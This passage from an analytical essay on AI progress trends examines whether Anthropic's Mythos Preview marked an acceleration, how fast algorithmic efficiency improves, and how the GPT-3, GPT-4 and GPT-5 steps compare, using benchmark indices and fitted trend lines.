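The ratio varies so much because the later line covers so little time. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, the same gain would have taken three months, and the ratio would have been about 2.9 instead of 4.3. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Anthropic probably did evaluate Mythos Preview after a longer delay than its other models. The score is also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model's capability precisely. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is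 the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker.

An outside analysis suggests less of a departure from the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an estimate of about 161 for Mythos Preview on Epoch's scale. That is close to Epoch's trend line for reasoning models, which was at 159.5 at the time, with a 90% range of 157 to 164. However, the estimate was converted from Anthropic's own AECI figures, so it is not independent evidence.

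The conversion may also be slightly off. Todd reports being told that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, using the one from October 2024 instead of June. The October version scores 134.3 on Epoch's list. If Anthropic also set GPT-5 at 150, its scale would stretch 15.7 of Epoch's points to 20. Every gain would then look 27% larger, and a score of 161 would really be about 158.6. The slope ratio would stay the same because both slopes would stretch equally. (Kaplan's figures from December put the June version at 130, so Anthropic may have corrected this since.)

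The two sides also used different comparisons. Anthropic measured the jump from its own earlier models, while the outside estimate compared Mythos Preview with the best models from any company. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic was about three months of progress behind OpenAI, with Opus 4.6 at 155.0 on Epoch's list and GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6. When a company catches up, its own trend bends sharply even if the industry's trend stays straight.

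Later public scores support this explanation. Epoch AI's data do not include Mythos Preview, but they include Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos Preview's successor, Claude Mythos 5. A straight line through the nine Claude models that raised Anthropic's best score on Epoch's index, from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, rises by 14.0 points a year. The table compares later Claude models with that line and with Epoch's line for reasoning models across the industry.

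| Model | Score on Epoch's index | Compared with Anthropic's earlier line | Compared with the industry line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 155.9 | +0.2 | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 157.7 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 162.5 | +4.6 | +0.5 |

Anthropic's private index shows the same pattern, with Opus 4.7 about 1 point above the earlier trend line and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. So the jump did not come only from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. It was real for Anthropic's models but hardly visible for the industry as a whole.

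The choice of benchmarks still affects the size of the jump. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. On individual public benchmarks, *How good is Mythos?* found Mythos Preview a month or two ahead of trend on average and about three months ahead on SWE-Bench Pro, where memorised answers may have helped. It found the model at most a few weeks ahead in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, called Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits.

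Anthropic's test was also limited because it counted only models that set a new record. Opus 4.7 was released nine days after Mythos Preview and fell almost exactly on the old trend line, but it could not affect the slope ratio. Neither could Opus 4.8, which Anthropic placed between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in capability.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the next model to set a record, was about as far above the historical line as Mythos Preview had been, and concluded that progress was "not further accelerating". The historical line rises 13.6 points a year, so a model that stays the same distance above it gains about 2 points in two months. At the steepest slope in the April report, the gain would have been more than 11 points. The trend had therefore shifted upwards once without becoming steeper.

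A one-time increase in model size would be expected to produce a one-time shift. Mowshowitz gives this explanation, and Todd also considers it plausible. Anthropic credits specific advances by human researchers, based on interviews with them, but has not published the details. The trend line is consistent with either explanation.

### How fast algorithms improve

Developers can raise capability by using more training compute or by using it better. Algorithmic progress is the second of these, measured by how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Ho and colleagues estimated it from

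$$C_m = k\ln F_m + b_m$$

where $F_m$ is the training compute of model $m$, $k$ is the gain in capability from more compute, and $b_m$ is the contribution of everything else.

They found $k$ by comparing models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same methods, so that compute was the main difference between them. At the average of 0.168 for the three Llama families, ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. With $k$ known, they could calculate $b_m$ for each frontier model, and it rose by 0.297 a year. To keep capability constant while $b$ rises by 0.297, $k \ln F$ has to fall by the same amount. The compute needed therefore shrinks each year by a factor of

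$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9$$

This is their central estimate of about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very sensitive to $k$. If capability at the frontier grows by $g$ a year and the logarithm of training compute by $r$, then $b$ grows by $g - kr$, and the yearly factor is

$$e^{(g-kr)/k} = e^{g/k - r}$$

With $g$ at 0.55, their averages imply that $r$ is about 1.5, meaning compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The table keeps $r$ at that value and varies the other two numbers. The columns use three rates of progress: the rate found with older data, the rate since 2023, and the rate after the 2024 break.

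| Gain from compute, $k$ | Progress of 0.42 a year | Progress of 0.55 a year | Progress of 0.69 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 1.8 times | 3.5 times | 7 times |
| 0.168 (average) | 2.7 times | 5.9 times | 13 times |
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 7 times | 22 times | 69 times |

The middle column closely matches the estimates Ho and colleagues reported for the separate families, which were 4-fold with Llama 2 and 20-fold with Llama 3.1. With statistical error, their estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold. They were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but had no strong reason to drop it. The earlier disputes also affect these estimates, because anyone who accepts the 2024 acceleration should believe that algorithmic progress has been faster since then, unless training compute also grew faster.

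Other methods did not narrow the range. Estimating $k$ from all models with known compute gave a 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold improvement a year, depending on the choice of frontier. Both estimates are probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit counts some of the algorithmic gain as an effect of compute. Fitting compute and release date together gave 20-fold. Looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave anything from 2-fold to 400-fold. This last method can be very unstable. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute, which at face value would be a 240-million-fold improvement a year.

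*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* reports a much faster rate with a similar direct method. It tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each level of Artificial Analysis's index. The median rate of improvement was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, but the rates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A reader objected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had inflated the result. Without those two, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

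Much of the gap between 6 and 60 comes from a difference in definition. The higher figure measures how quickly others can reach a level the leader has already reached, when they can learn from its published methods or train on its models' answers. Ho and colleagues instead asked how much improved methods contribute at the frontier, and excluded models trained on other models' output.

Both estimates count only training compute, so any gain from a larger inference budget looks like better algorithms. A reader discussing the catch-up estimate noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without, with the same training compute. If growing inference budgets and other testing effort accounted for 0.1 of the 0.297 units a year, the frontier estimate would drop from 5.9-fold to 3.2-fold.

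A single yearly factor may also be the wrong way to describe progress. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, has an advantage over the earlier LSTM design that grows with compute. Such an improvement raises $k$ as well as $b$, so it helps developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones. Ho and colleagues allowed for this possibility but did not have enough data to test it.

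### From GPT-3 to GPT-4 to GPT-5

The suggestion that GPT-5 was perhaps twice as big a step as GPT-4 comes from the version of the fit that includes data from before 2023. In that version, Ho and colleagues put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort at 2.61. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is 0.61 and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 0.99, which is 1.6 times as large rather than twice.

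Even that ratio depends on the choice of models and data. "GPT-3" here is text-davinci-001, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. If the original 2020 model would have scored lower, the measured step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is too small. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 includes the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4.5, which came before GPT-5 and does not reason at length, scored 2.08 in the same fit, 0.46 above GPT-4. That gain is smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

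Epoch AI's extended data lead to a third answer. InstructGPT, another version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scores 104.6 there, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the two steps are almost equal, at 21 and 24 points. By these scores, the earlier step was slightly smaller but nearly twice as fast per year, because GPT-4 came 14 months after InstructGPT and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4. InstructGPT's 90% interval runs from 80 to 112, so even if GPT-4's score were exact, the earlier step could be anywhere from 14 to 46 points. The scores are too uncertain to show which step was larger, and the public impression that GPT-4 was the bigger advance may be right.

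### Which conclusions survive

Two of these conclusions hold under every method tried here. Developers need less training compute each year to reach the same scores, although central estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 2-fold to 60-fold. The Mythos models were also ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend on both Anthropic's private index and Epoch's public one.

The speed-up of 2024 is less certain. It appears on three of four measures and with several kinds of curve, but its size depends heavily on GPT-4's score and on how much of the gain from reasoning counts as elicitation. Like any claim about a change in speed, it also depends on how the scale is spaced. Changing the comparison line is enough to overturn the claim that Mythos Preview marked an acceleration of AI as a whole. Changing the dataset or leaving out reasoning models is enough to overturn the claim that GPT-5 was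 a bigger step than GPT-4.
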